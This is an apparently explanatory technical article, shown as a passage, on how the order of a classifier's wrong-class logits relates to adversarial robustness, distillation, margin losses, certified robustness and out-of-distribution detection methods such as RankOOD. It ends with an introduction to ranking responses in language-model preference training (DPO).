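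AutoAttack does this with four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists them:

- a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss;
- a version of PGD that lowers the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, a ratio that stays the same if every logit doubles;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class;
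- Square, which alters square patches of the image at random and needs no gradients.

*Beyond Accuracy* reports that nearly all networks without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. Even after adversarial training, testing with PGD alone can overstate robustness. For one training method on CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

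An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can also miss errors because several wrong classes compete. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with three classes and two input coordinates. The logits are $-x_2$ for cat, $-x_1$ for dog and $x_1$ for truck. At the point (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker may move the point by up to 0.8.

Cross-entropy rises most if the attacker moves straight up to (0, −0.2), where cat's logit is still the highest by 0.2. A diagonal move to about (0.57, −0.43) changes the prediction to truck, even though cross-entropy is lower there (0.920 against 0.970). The straight move raises the loss more because it brings the logits of both wrong classes closer to cat's, but only one of them has to exceed cat's to cause an error.

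### What a student loses when the order is scrambled

The most direct evidence about order comes from a distillation experiment by Seguin and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 and used the model from the 40th pass through the data as the teacher. The teacher had 74.0% accuracy on clean images and 41.5% robust accuracy.

They then ran several random variations of each training image through the teacher and averaged the logits. A student of the same design learned to match these averages on clean images, so it never trained on an adversarial example. In further runs, they altered the teacher's logits before training the student.

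| Logits the student learned from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| All but the top class shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Teacher's mistakes corrected, then all but the top class shuffled | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in a standard network's order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. Seguin and colleagues checked on a few networks that the full set of attacks gave similar results.

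Shuffling isolates the effect of the order fairly well, because it changes which wrong class gets which logit but keeps the top class and the set of values the same. If the teacher's logits are cat 3, truck 2, dog 1 and ship 0, a shuffled target might be cat 3, dog 2, ship 1 and truck 0. Shuffling removed more than half of the student's robustness. Replacing the lower logits with their average, so that all nine wrong classes tie for second place, had a similar effect.

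Seguin and colleagues also varied how many of the top classes they kept in place, shuffling the rest. Keeping only the first preserved 44% of the unaltered student's robustness, while keeping the top three preserved almost 80%, so second and third place held much of the useful information. The student needed the top seven to get within 1% of full transfer.

The third row of the table shows why the shuffled targets still worked to some extent. The teacher misclassified 19.6% of the training images. When it labels a cat photograph "dog", the student learns that this cat looks like a dog, even if the rest of the order is random. Swapping the logits of the wrongly predicted class and the true class removed that information and nearly all the robustness.

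The last row is harder to interpret. Seguin and colleagues reassigned the robust teacher's values to the classes so that they followed a standard network's order. The resulting student had no robustness, so the robust teacher's values are not enough without the teacher's order. But standard networks usually classify nearly all their training images correctly, so this change also removed the robust teacher's informative mistakes. A useful control would correct those mistakes and leave the other classes in the teacher's order, but the results table doesn't include this control.

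The table also omits the reverse test, which would combine a robust network's order with a standard network's values to show whether the order is enough. Comparing teachers from different stages of training is a partial substitute. Students of a teacher from the 20th pass reached nearly 40% robust accuracy, while students of a teacher from the 200th had none, although that teacher was still robust. By then, its logit gaps on the training images resembled those of a standard network. This suggests that the right order does not make a student robust if the values are wrong, but the later teacher may also have had a different order, and it probably made fewer mistakes on the training images.

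Whether a student trained on unaltered images becomes robust also depends on the training method. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a student to match a robust teacher's probabilities on clean CIFAR-10 images. The teacher had 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and the student had 0.52%.

Seguin and colleagues trained their student to match the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities, which raised robust accuracy by 25 percentage points for one teacher. This loss gives a difference of 1 between the eighth and ninth logits the same weight as a difference of 1 at the top, whereas after softmax the lower difference can nearly disappear. The two studies also used different networks and teachers, so the loss may not fully explain why their results differ.

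A single fixed order for each class probably could not replace the teacher's logits. Seguin and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks gave more varied orders to images of the same class than standard networks did. Putting dog second for every cat image would lose that variation. The altered targets also affected the early layers of the non-robust students, where attacked images were already less separable by a linear classifier, according to one measure.

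### Margin and rate of change

Many robust training methods ignore the order of the wrong classes and try to widen the margin instead. The margin matters only relative to how fast the logits change with the pixels, so scaling up every logit doesn't improve robustness. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, state that an attack within the allowed limit cannot change a correct prediction if the margin is at least that limit times the sum of two rates: the fastest the true logit can change and the fastest any logit can change.

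With a margin of 1 and rates that add up to 20, an attack within the usual limit can reduce the margin by at most 0.62, so the prediction is safe. If training doubles the margin but quadruples the rates, an attack can reduce the margin by up to 2.48, which is more than the new margin of 2, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to be safe. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares training methods in a similar way, separating the margin a network starts with from the amount an attack removes.

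Scaling the logits can make a network appear more robust than it is. If the cat logit leads by 100, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is about $10^{-44}$, and a computer may round it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the same changes to the input still fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking, which can also have other causes.

Making the second choice clearer may also narrow the margin between the top two logits. If the logits are 3 for cat and −1 for dog, truck and ship, the margin is 4. Raising dog to 0 and lowering truck and ship to −1.5 keeps the sum at zero and makes dog a clear second, but it cuts the margin to 3. Whether this makes an attack easier depends on how fast the logits change as the input changes.

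### Three losses that widen the margin

Li and colleagues, who found that attacks often end in the class originally ranked second, designed their Probabilistically Compact loss to push the leading wrong classes further away. It compares probabilities:

$$L_{\text{PC}} = \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0,\; p_j + \xi - p_y)$$

Li and colleagues set $\xi$ to 0.995, so the loss reaches zero only when the true class's probability exceeds every other class's by at least 0.995. For the logits cat 3, truck 2, dog 1 and ship 0, the loss is 1.409 if the label is cat. Because a network could satisfy this condition by scaling up its logits, they add a penalty of 0.05 times the logit margin. This penalty conflicts with the first term, which reaches zero only if the logit margin is at least 6.

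Training used clean images, first with cross-entropy and then with the new loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.04, slightly above the usual limit.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Probabilistically Compact loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| One large step (FGSM) | 4.3% | 53.1% |
| 40 steps of PGD | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| 40 steps with momentum (MIM) | 0.0% | 34.3% |

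These would be remarkable results for training without adversarial examples, but Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and some of their other results suggest gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 0.015, accuracy was 52.6% against PGD and 48.9% against MIM, which both use the network's exact gradients. SPSA estimates the gradients by trying small random changes, so it should normally be a weaker attack, but it reduced accuracy to 22.1%.

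On CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.2 lowered accuracy against MIM only from 34.3% to 32.4%. At the larger limit, MIM examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 11.2%. Li and colleagues argue that their method doesn't depend on masking, partly because PGD was more effective with direct access than with examples from another network. Even the 22.1% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 3.9% for cross-entropy, so there may be some real gain, but its size is unknown.

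They also combined the loss with adversarial training, which raised accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 11.4% to 33.7%. But their baseline was weak. Kanai and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training reached 48.0% against AutoAttack, though with a slightly smaller perturbation limit and a different network.

Kanai and colleagues' own method has better evidence behind it. It builds on the one-versus-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision:

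$$L_{\text{OVR}} = -s_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{s_k})$$

For the same cat photograph, this loss is 4.182 and cross-entropy is 0.440. This loss pushes down the truck, dog and ship logits with slopes of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, while the slopes for cross-entropy are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Kanai and colleagues prove that if the logits start at zero and move freely, the margin eventually becomes twice as large as with cross-entropy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the margin was 1.87 times as large.

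Applying this loss to every image made the network overfit, so the switching version applies it only to the attacked images with the smallest margins in each batch and uses cross-entropy for the rest. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, it applied the loss to 40% of the attacked images in each batch. The table gives accuracy under the full AutoAttack with the usual limit. TRADES, another training method, penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

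| Data and network | Adversarial training | With switching loss | TRADES | TRADES with switching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 51.9% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% |

The gains over adversarial training are modest (0.6 to 2.9 points, averaged over three runs) but statistically significant. The loss also raised the robust accuracy of a stronger network, trained with a million extra synthetic images, from 59.3% to 60.9%.

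A doubled margin alone would prove little, so Kanai and colleagues also estimated the rates of change from the slopes at each image. With the switching loss, fewer images had margins too small for the guarantee, which suggests that the margin grew faster than the rates.

They developed the method after finding that several competing methods, which give more weight to images near the decision boundary, did well against PGD but badly under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, two of these, GAIRAT and MAIL, reached only 37.7% and 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below ordinary adversarial training. Their margins had shrunk towards zero even on easy images.

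The high error margin loss, which Spratling and Schütt (2025) introduced in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, works directly on logits. Each wrong class has an error of

$$e_j = \max(0,\; s_j - s_y + \mu)$$

and the true class has an error of zero. The loss is the average of the errors that are at least as large as the mean error, so it concentrates on the worst offenders. On CIFAR-10, the required margin $\mu$ is 0.2. If the running example's label is dog, the errors are 2.2 for cat, 1.2 for truck and 0 for the rest. The mean is 0.85, and the loss is the average of 2.2 and 1.2, which is 1.7. (The worked values in the paper match this formula only after taking the square root of each error, which would give 1.29 here.)

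Spratling and Schütt trained on clean images and tested with AutoAttack. The network rejects images on which its confidence is low, with a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified clean images. Unlike robust accuracy, their main score counts an attacked image as a success if the network either classifies it correctly and accepts it or misclassifies it and rejects it.

The new loss scored consistently higher than cross-entropy across 15 combinations of data and network, but ordinary robust accuracy was low for every loss. AutoAttack is designed only to change the prediction. An attacker who knew about the rejection rule could also aim for high confidence, which might remove the new loss's advantage.

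None of the three losses determines which wrong class comes second. Swapping the dog and truck logits on a cat photograph leaves all three losses unchanged, so even the gains from the switching loss are evidence for controlling margins rather than the order.

### Why logit pairing failed

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018, aims to preserve the full set of logits under attack. It adds a penalty to adversarial training for each class's difference between its logit on the clean image, $s_c$, and its logit on the attacked image, $\tilde s_c$:

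$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c (s_c - \tilde s_c)^2$$

If the penalty reached zero, the attacked image would keep the same class order as the clean one. But it is easier to reduce the penalty by shrinking the logits. Halving every logit cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any predictions.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found that much of logit pairing's effect comes from making logits smaller. On CIFAR-10, logit pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Penalising large logits during adversarial training, without pairing, produced slightly more than half of logit pairing's gain against a ten-step PGD attack.

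Summers and Dinneen report that other researchers later attacked a logit-paired ImageNet network with many more steps and found that it wasn't robust. In Summers and Dinneen's own tests, the gains on smaller datasets held against PGD with up to 1,000 steps, but they couldn't test against AutoAttack, which did not exist yet.

In the same paper, with enough label smoothing, a network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images kept more than 40% accuracy against ten steps of PGD. At one strong smoothing setting, the range of its logits shrank from about 20 to 1.2. Seguin and colleagues cite several later studies in which label smoothing hid useful gradients and protected against only a few kinds of attack.

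Part of the reason may be that smoothing creates a tie among the wrong classes. An attack on cross-entropy can then be less effective because it raises the logits of several wrong classes at once, as in the example with two coordinates.

### Features that classes share

Recent work on the features inside robust networks offers a possible reason why the wrong classes matter. Wheels help to identify both cars and trucks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, call such features cross-class features and measure a network's reliance on them as follows:

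1. Attack the test images.
2. For each attacked image, multiply every feature by its weight in the true class's logit, which gives that feature's contribution.
3. Average the contributions over all images of a class.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of classes and add up the positive values.

They tracked this score during adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Stage of training | Robust accuracy | Shared-feature score |
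|---|---|---|
| 10th pass | 36.9% | 16.7 |
| Most robust version | 47.8% | 25.6 |
| End of training | 42.5% | 9.0 |

Robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then declines during adversarial training, a problem called robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues think the labels lead the network to drop features that classes share. Wheels in a photograph of a car raise the truck logit as well as the car logit, and the loss penalises the higher truck logit because the label gives all the probability to "car". Late in training, the network can lower its loss further by relying on features that only cars have. But wheels also help to separate cars from cats and frogs, so dropping them makes the network easier to attack.

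They prove a version of this in a simplified model with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and each pair of classes shares one. When the limit on attack size in training exceeds a threshold, the network gives the shared features no weight, although some weight on them would always make its predictions more robust. Softer labels raise the threshold. In experiments, a network trained with both adversarial examples and distillation kept using the shared features until the end of training, and its robustness hardly declined.

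Most of the experimental evidence is correlational. Networks also memorise more of their training images late in training, which could lower robustness even if the loss of shared features had no effect. Adversarial training with single-step attacks takes less compute, but robust accuracy can suddenly collapse to almost zero. When this happened, the score also fell, to 2.1.

This account fits Seguin and colleagues' results, because a target that puts truck second for a photograph of a car rewards the network for keeping the wheel feature, whereas a shuffled target may put frog second. A ranking loss could do the same, but Wei and colleagues did not train with one or count second-ranked classes. Their proof also uses plain label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same probability. In their model, it is enough that the labels give the wrong classes some probability. Real classes are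 less symmetrical, so their specific order may matter more.

### Distillation and certified robustness

Even when AutoAttack finds no error, one may exist. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the limit can alter a prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the prediction is correct and the proof succeeds, so true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy.

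Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are hard to verify. Melis and colleagues gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each of ten images, and it certified none of them for any of their adversarially trained teachers.

AD-CERT trains a student with a mixture of two losses. The first is a distillation loss, which trains the student to match, on an attacked image, the probabilities the teacher gives the clean image. The second uses interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each unit's value under any permitted change to the image. If the cat logit must lie between 2 and 4 and the dog logit between 1 and 2.5, the worst-case margin of cat over dog is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The second loss is the cross-entropy of these worst-case differences. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so training has to narrow them.

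The distillation term is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, even on the attacked image, so it specifies both the order of the logits and the gaps between them. With cross-entropy on a single label, widening the gap between that label's logit and the others always lowers the loss further.

The closest comparison is MTL-IBP, which mixes the same interval loss with ordinary cross-entropy on attacked images.

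| Data and limit | MTL-IBP, certified | AD-CERT, certified | AD-CERT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73% | 28.19% | 31.14% |

The teacher's probabilities therefore appear to add about half a point of certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP figures come from an earlier benchmark, not from runs alongside AD-CERT, so a difference this small could have other causes. Certification also lowers accuracy on clean images. At the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and the certified student had 53.69%.

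Melis and colleagues also tried distillation on attacked images without the interval loss. With the 8/255 limit, the student reached 41.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to its teacher's 42.48%. Distillation from the same teacher on clean images alone had transferred almost no robustness, so the transfer depended on training the student to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images.

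## Can a trained class order reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Networks trained to produce a fixed class order detect unfamiliar inputs somewhat better, but most of the improvement remains when the detector ignores the order and uses only ordinary confidence measures.

An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if it belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. A network trained only on cats, dogs, trucks and ships will still give a photograph of a piano one of those four labels. The simplest detector rejects inputs whose highest class probability is low, but it fails if the network gives "truck" a high probability for the piano.

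### From typical orders to CRAFT

When a network gives an image of a piano a high truck logit, the order of the other classes may still show that the image is unfamiliar. If the network usually ranks ship second for truck photographs but ranks cat second for the piano, that order is a warning sign. In *Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Perspectives on Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Karunanayake reports that networks trained with cross-entropy order the classes more consistently for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The thesis describes ExCeL, a detector that combines the network's highest logit with a score for the class order, without changing the network.

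*CRAFT* (Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla, 2025) goes further and fine-tunes the network to sharpen its typical orders. It describes each class by a table of how often every other class takes each place in the order. In an example from Denipitiyage and colleagues, shown here with the class names of the running example, cat comes first in all 100 correctly classified images of one class.

| Class | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
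|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Truck | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Ship | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Each column is a probability distribution over classes. CRAFT fine-tunes the network to learn these distributions, then measures how far a new input departs from the distributions of its predicted class. According to Karunanayake and colleagues, the fine-tuning doesn't harm classification of the known classes.

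The three researchers behind CRAFT worked with Denipitiyage on its successor, RankOOD. They object that CRAFT requires changes to the network's architecture and ignores the relative order of the places.

### How RankOOD works

RankOOD replaces the table with a single order for each class. It has four steps:

1. Build the table for each class from a network trained with cross-entropy, using the training images that it classifies correctly.
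2. Choose the order that fits the table best.
3. Train a new network with cross-entropy plus a Plackett-Luce loss on that order.
4. Score a new input by how far its logits depart from the order and the usual logit values of its predicted class.

The second step uses integer programming to assign a 0 or 1 to every pairing of a class with a place. Each place must get exactly one class, no class may appear twice, and the chosen pairings should have the highest total probability. In the table, the order dog, truck, ship has the highest total, 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.80 = 2.35.

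Taking the most common class at each place would give the same order here, but it could list a class twice, for example if dog were the most common in both second and third place. The total adds up the places separately, so the chosen order isn't necessarily the most common complete order.

With 1,000 classes, this step took Denipitiyage and colleagues about 1,414 seconds per class, or more than 16 days for all of them, run one at a time. They suggest an approximate method that takes 0.2 seconds. Matching classes to places is also a standard assignment problem, for which much faster exact methods exist.

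In the third step, the Plackett-Luce loss has a weight of 0.5 to 1, depending on the dataset. For the larger sets of classes, it covers only the top and bottom of the order.

The score in the fourth step is more complicated. Let $\pi_i$ be the class that should take place $i$ and $r_i$ the number of places from $i$ to the bottom that hold the wrong class. Denipitiyage and colleagues compute

$$u_i = \frac{s_{\pi_i}}{\gamma^{r_i}} - \text{Ref}_i, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_i w_i \log \text{softmax}(u)_i$$

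where $\gamma$ is a constant of at least 1 and $\text{Ref}_i$ is a high value for the logit at that place, the 95th percentile among training images that follow the order fairly well.

Suppose the expected order is cat, dog, truck, ship, the reference values are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and $\gamma$ is 2. An input whose logits equal the reference values has $u = (0, 0, 0, 0)$, and softmax gives first place a share of 0.25. If dog and truck swap logits, $u$ becomes (−2.25, −1.75, 0, 0) and the share falls to 0.046. But an input whose logits are in the expected order but ten times smaller has a share of 0.041, so the score depends on the size of the logits as well as their order.

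The weights $w_i$ come from a linear regression on validation images, both familiar and unfamiliar. RankOOD therefore uses unfamiliar images to tune the detector, but not to train the network.

### Error on similar and dissimilar inputs

Denipitiyage and colleagues compared RankOOD with 34 other methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200 (a set of 200 ImageNet classes), and did three runs per dataset.

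The benchmark groups unfamiliar images by whether they resemble the known classes. For CIFAR-10, the similar images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the dissimilar ones show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, dissimilar | ImageNet-200, similar | ImageNet-200, dissimilar |
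|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.17% | 31.72% | 54.80% | 58.70% | 54.82% | 35.43% |
| ExCeL | 66.55% | 40.03% | 55.21% | 52.24% | 57.90% | 28.45% |
| CRAFT | 31.94% | 19.40% | 53.73% | 51.86% | 54.62% | 32.67% |
| RankOOD | 31.72% | 20.96% | 52.59% | 47.44% | 50.05% | 27.73% |
| LogitNorm | 29.34% | 13.81% | 62.89% | 53.61% | 56.46% | 26.11% |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.84% | 13.13% | 30.73% | 54.82% | 52.30% | 34.17% |

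Outlier Exposure trains on extra unfamiliar images. Among the methods that don't, RankOOD has the lowest average error on similar inputs, at 44.79%, followed by CRAFT at 46.76%. On dissimilar inputs, RankOOD's average error of 32.04% is slightly worse than the 31.18% of LogitNorm, which holds the overall size of the logits fixed during training.

RankOOD's best-known result is a 4.3% relative reduction in error on similar inputs for ImageNet-200. The error fell by 2.25 percentage points, from 52.30% for Outlier Exposure to 50.05% for RankOOD, which still accepts about half of these images.

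Outlier Exposure's low average error on similar inputs is partly misleading. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it wrongly accepted only 0.21% of TinyImageNet images but 61.26% of CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that it mostly learned to recognise the kind of unfamiliar image it was trained on. RankOOD wrongly accepted 49.47% and 55.71%, respectively.

### Does the order do the work?

ExCeL, which uses the order without retraining, did worse than the highest probability on similar inputs for all three datasets. RankOOD's score also needs the retrained network. On networks trained with cross-entropy alone, its average AUROC was 87.51% on CIFAR-10 and 84.10% on ImageNet-200, compared with 89.38% and 86.73% for the highest probability. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%.

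Denipitiyage and colleagues found that, after retraining the classifier, ordinary scores worked about as well as their own RankOOD score. On ImageNet-200, RankOOD's score reached 88.70%, and four ordinary scores ranged from 87.31% to 88.78%. The researchers conclude that most of the gain comes from the training.

One test separates the effect of RankOOD's training from that of its score. The known data was CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were house numbers. A detector using only the highest class probability wrongly accepted 24.24% of the house numbers after ordinary training and 15.22% after RankOOD's training. Switching to RankOOD's score, which also uses the classes below first place, lowered this to 12.23%. The training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

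The sizes of the logits suggest a reason. For one CIFAR-100 class, the average logit after RankOOD's training was 53.72 in first place, −4.18 in 91st and −58.33 in last. On unfamiliar images, the logits stayed near zero in every place. The Plackett-Luce loss tends to keep widening the gaps between logits that are already in the correct order, and this apparently affects familiar images much more than unfamiliar ones. A detector can therefore use the sizes of the logits without checking their order.

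### How closely images followed the order

Denipitiyage and colleagues measured whether the network reproduced the trained order. For each predicted class and each place, they calculated how often the intended class appeared there when all higher places were correct. For second place, this is how often the intended class came second, which the distillation studies never reported. On CIFAR-10 images, these probabilities exceeded 0.84 for the five classes in their main figure.

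This is good evidence that a ranking loss can control which class a classifier ranks second. The conditions were easy, though, because a lookup table keyed on the predicted class would have given the intended order every time.

The complete order is harder to get right. If each of the eight places from second to ninth were right with probability 0.84, the whole order would be right for only 25% of images.

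Two reported values cast some doubt on the measure. For images predicted as airplanes, Denipitiyage and colleagues give a probability of 0.92 for the last of the ten places, and 0.55 when the images are unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100. Both values should be 1, because once nine classes are in the right places, only the right place is left for the tenth. The calculation must therefore differ somehow from its description.

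The researchers' main tables don't include accuracy on the known classes. A plot for CIFAR-100 shows that it ranged from roughly 72% to 78%, depending on which places in the class order the loss covered. Training on only the top places gave lower accuracy than including the bottom ones, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of separating similar classes. The lower accuracy matters to anyone who wants to control which class comes second, because that means training the top places.

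Detection was also unstable when the loss covered only a few top places or only a few bottom ones. Covering the top ten and bottom ten places together gave the best balance of accuracy and detection, and adding more places eventually made detection worse.

### A ranking loss of a different kind

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three other losses on the same benchmark and type of network. One of these, average-precision loss, is a ranking loss, but it ranks images within a class instead of classes within an image.

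For the class cat, the loss function sorts a batch of images by their cat logits and is lowest when all the cat photographs come first. If the batch contains two cat photographs and they come first and third, the precisions at those positions are 1/1 and 2/3. Their average is 0.833, and the loss is one minus that average, or 0.167. The total loss is the sum of the losses for every class.

The difference is easy to see with two photographs and two classes.

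| Photograph | Cat logit | Dog logit |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 2 |
| A dog | 0 | 3 |

A network can predict dog for both a cat photograph and a dog photograph and still have an average-precision loss of zero, as long as the cat photograph has the higher cat logit and the dog photograph has the higher dog logit. This is because the average-precision loss compares different photographs' logits for the same class, whereas the Plackett-Luce loss compares one photograph's logits for different classes. Results from the average-precision loss therefore can't show whether training a class order helps.

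The other two losses use distances between features. Prototype loss pulls each image towards a central point for its class, and triplet loss makes images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. The table gives AUROC (higher is better) for all four losses, averaged over five runs, along with the figures that Denipitiyage and colleagues report for CRAFT and RankOOD.

| Training | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, dissimilar | ImageNet-200, similar | ImageNet-200, dissimilar |
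|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23% | 90.98% | 80.94% | 80.46% | 83.54% | 91.16% |
| Average precision | 88.80% | 92.34% | 79.32% | 77.68% | 82.47% | 90.54% |
| Prototype | 87.87% | 91.28% | 79.95% | 79.85% | 80.78% | 89.73% |
| Triplet | 88.85% | 92.25% | 76.95% | 80.50% | 74.44% | 84.70% |
| CRAFT | 91.11% | 93.94% | 80.90% | 82.03% | 83.65% | 90.88% |
| RankOOD | 90.21% | 93.19% | 80.67% | 83.63% | 85.30% | 92.14% |

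Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default of the four losses they compared. Average-precision loss matched its accuracy on the known classes but detected unfamiliar inputs less well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Triplet loss had 68.12% accuracy on ImageNet-200, compared with 86.66% for cross-entropy. Each loss used its own detection score, so the differences in detection aren't due to training alone.

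RankOOD beats Genç and colleagues' cross-entropy networks in five of the six columns, by 1 to 3 points, and is slightly behind in the other. Some of that lead may come from longer training. RankOOD's networks made 500 passes through the CIFAR images and 300 through ImageNet-200, while the cross-entropy networks made 100 and 90. A fair test would train both for the same number of passes.

The tuning images may also help RankOOD. It fits its weights on the benchmark's validation data, in which the unfamiliar images come from TinyImageNet for both CIFAR datasets, according to Genç and colleagues. Other TinyImageNet images make up half of RankOOD's test on similar inputs.

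### When the order misleads

A familiar image can break the typical order because it is ambiguous. The counts in the table of 100 cat images imply that only 70 to 75 follow the complete order of cat, dog, truck, ship. A detector that rejected every image that departs from this order would reject at least a quarter of the correctly classified cats, but the benchmark allows it to reject only 5% of familiar images.

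Retraining should make the order more consistent, but it also teaches the network to rank dog second even for a cat that looks more like a truck than a dog. If the network's ranking for such an image still departs from the trained order, the detector treats an ambiguous image as unfamiliar. Peterson and colleagues collected human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, so researchers could check whether the familiar images that RankOOD rejects are the ones people disagree about.

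The opposite mistake happens when an unfamiliar image's logits follow the trained order. A lynx could cause this because it resembles a cat, and the features that raise the cat logit probably raise the dog logit too. If the order were random, it would almost never match, since with ten classes there are 362,880 ways to arrange the nine below first place.

An unfamiliar input whose features resemble a weaker version of a cat's will probably produce the same class order as a cat. If the last layer's biases are zero, halving the strength of the features also halves the logits, from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The order is unchanged, so only the size of the logits can distinguish the input from a cat.

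The results fit this explanation. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, RankOOD wrongly accepted 15.75% of house numbers but 35.42% of CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the known classes. These averages include many unfamiliar images that the network was unsure about anyway. The method's main promise is to catch unfamiliar images that receive a high probability. Testing that would require measuring the error on confident predictions alone.

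## What does a ranking loss control when the outputs are a language model's responses?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it acts as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. But people usually compare whole responses, so training on their preferences means ranking responses instead of tokens.

### From tokens to responses

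The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens so far. Its log-probability is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

A response of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.135, has a score of about −10. Every extra token lowers the score, so long responses tend to rank below short ones.

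With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible responses of ten tokens, so nobody can list and sort them. Sorting the tokens at each step doesn't necessarily put the full responses in order. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. If "Yes" has two equally likely continuations and "No" has one with probability 0.9, the most likely full response begins with "No" and has probability 0.36, while each response beginning with "Yes" has probability 0.30.

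### Direct preference optimisation

Preference data pair each prompt with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The older way to use them is to train a separate model to predict a reward $r$ for each response, then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best model for a given reward satisfies

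$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the pairwise logistic loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO):

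$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The loss depends only on $m$, which is how far the preferred response has gained on the rejected one since the reference model.

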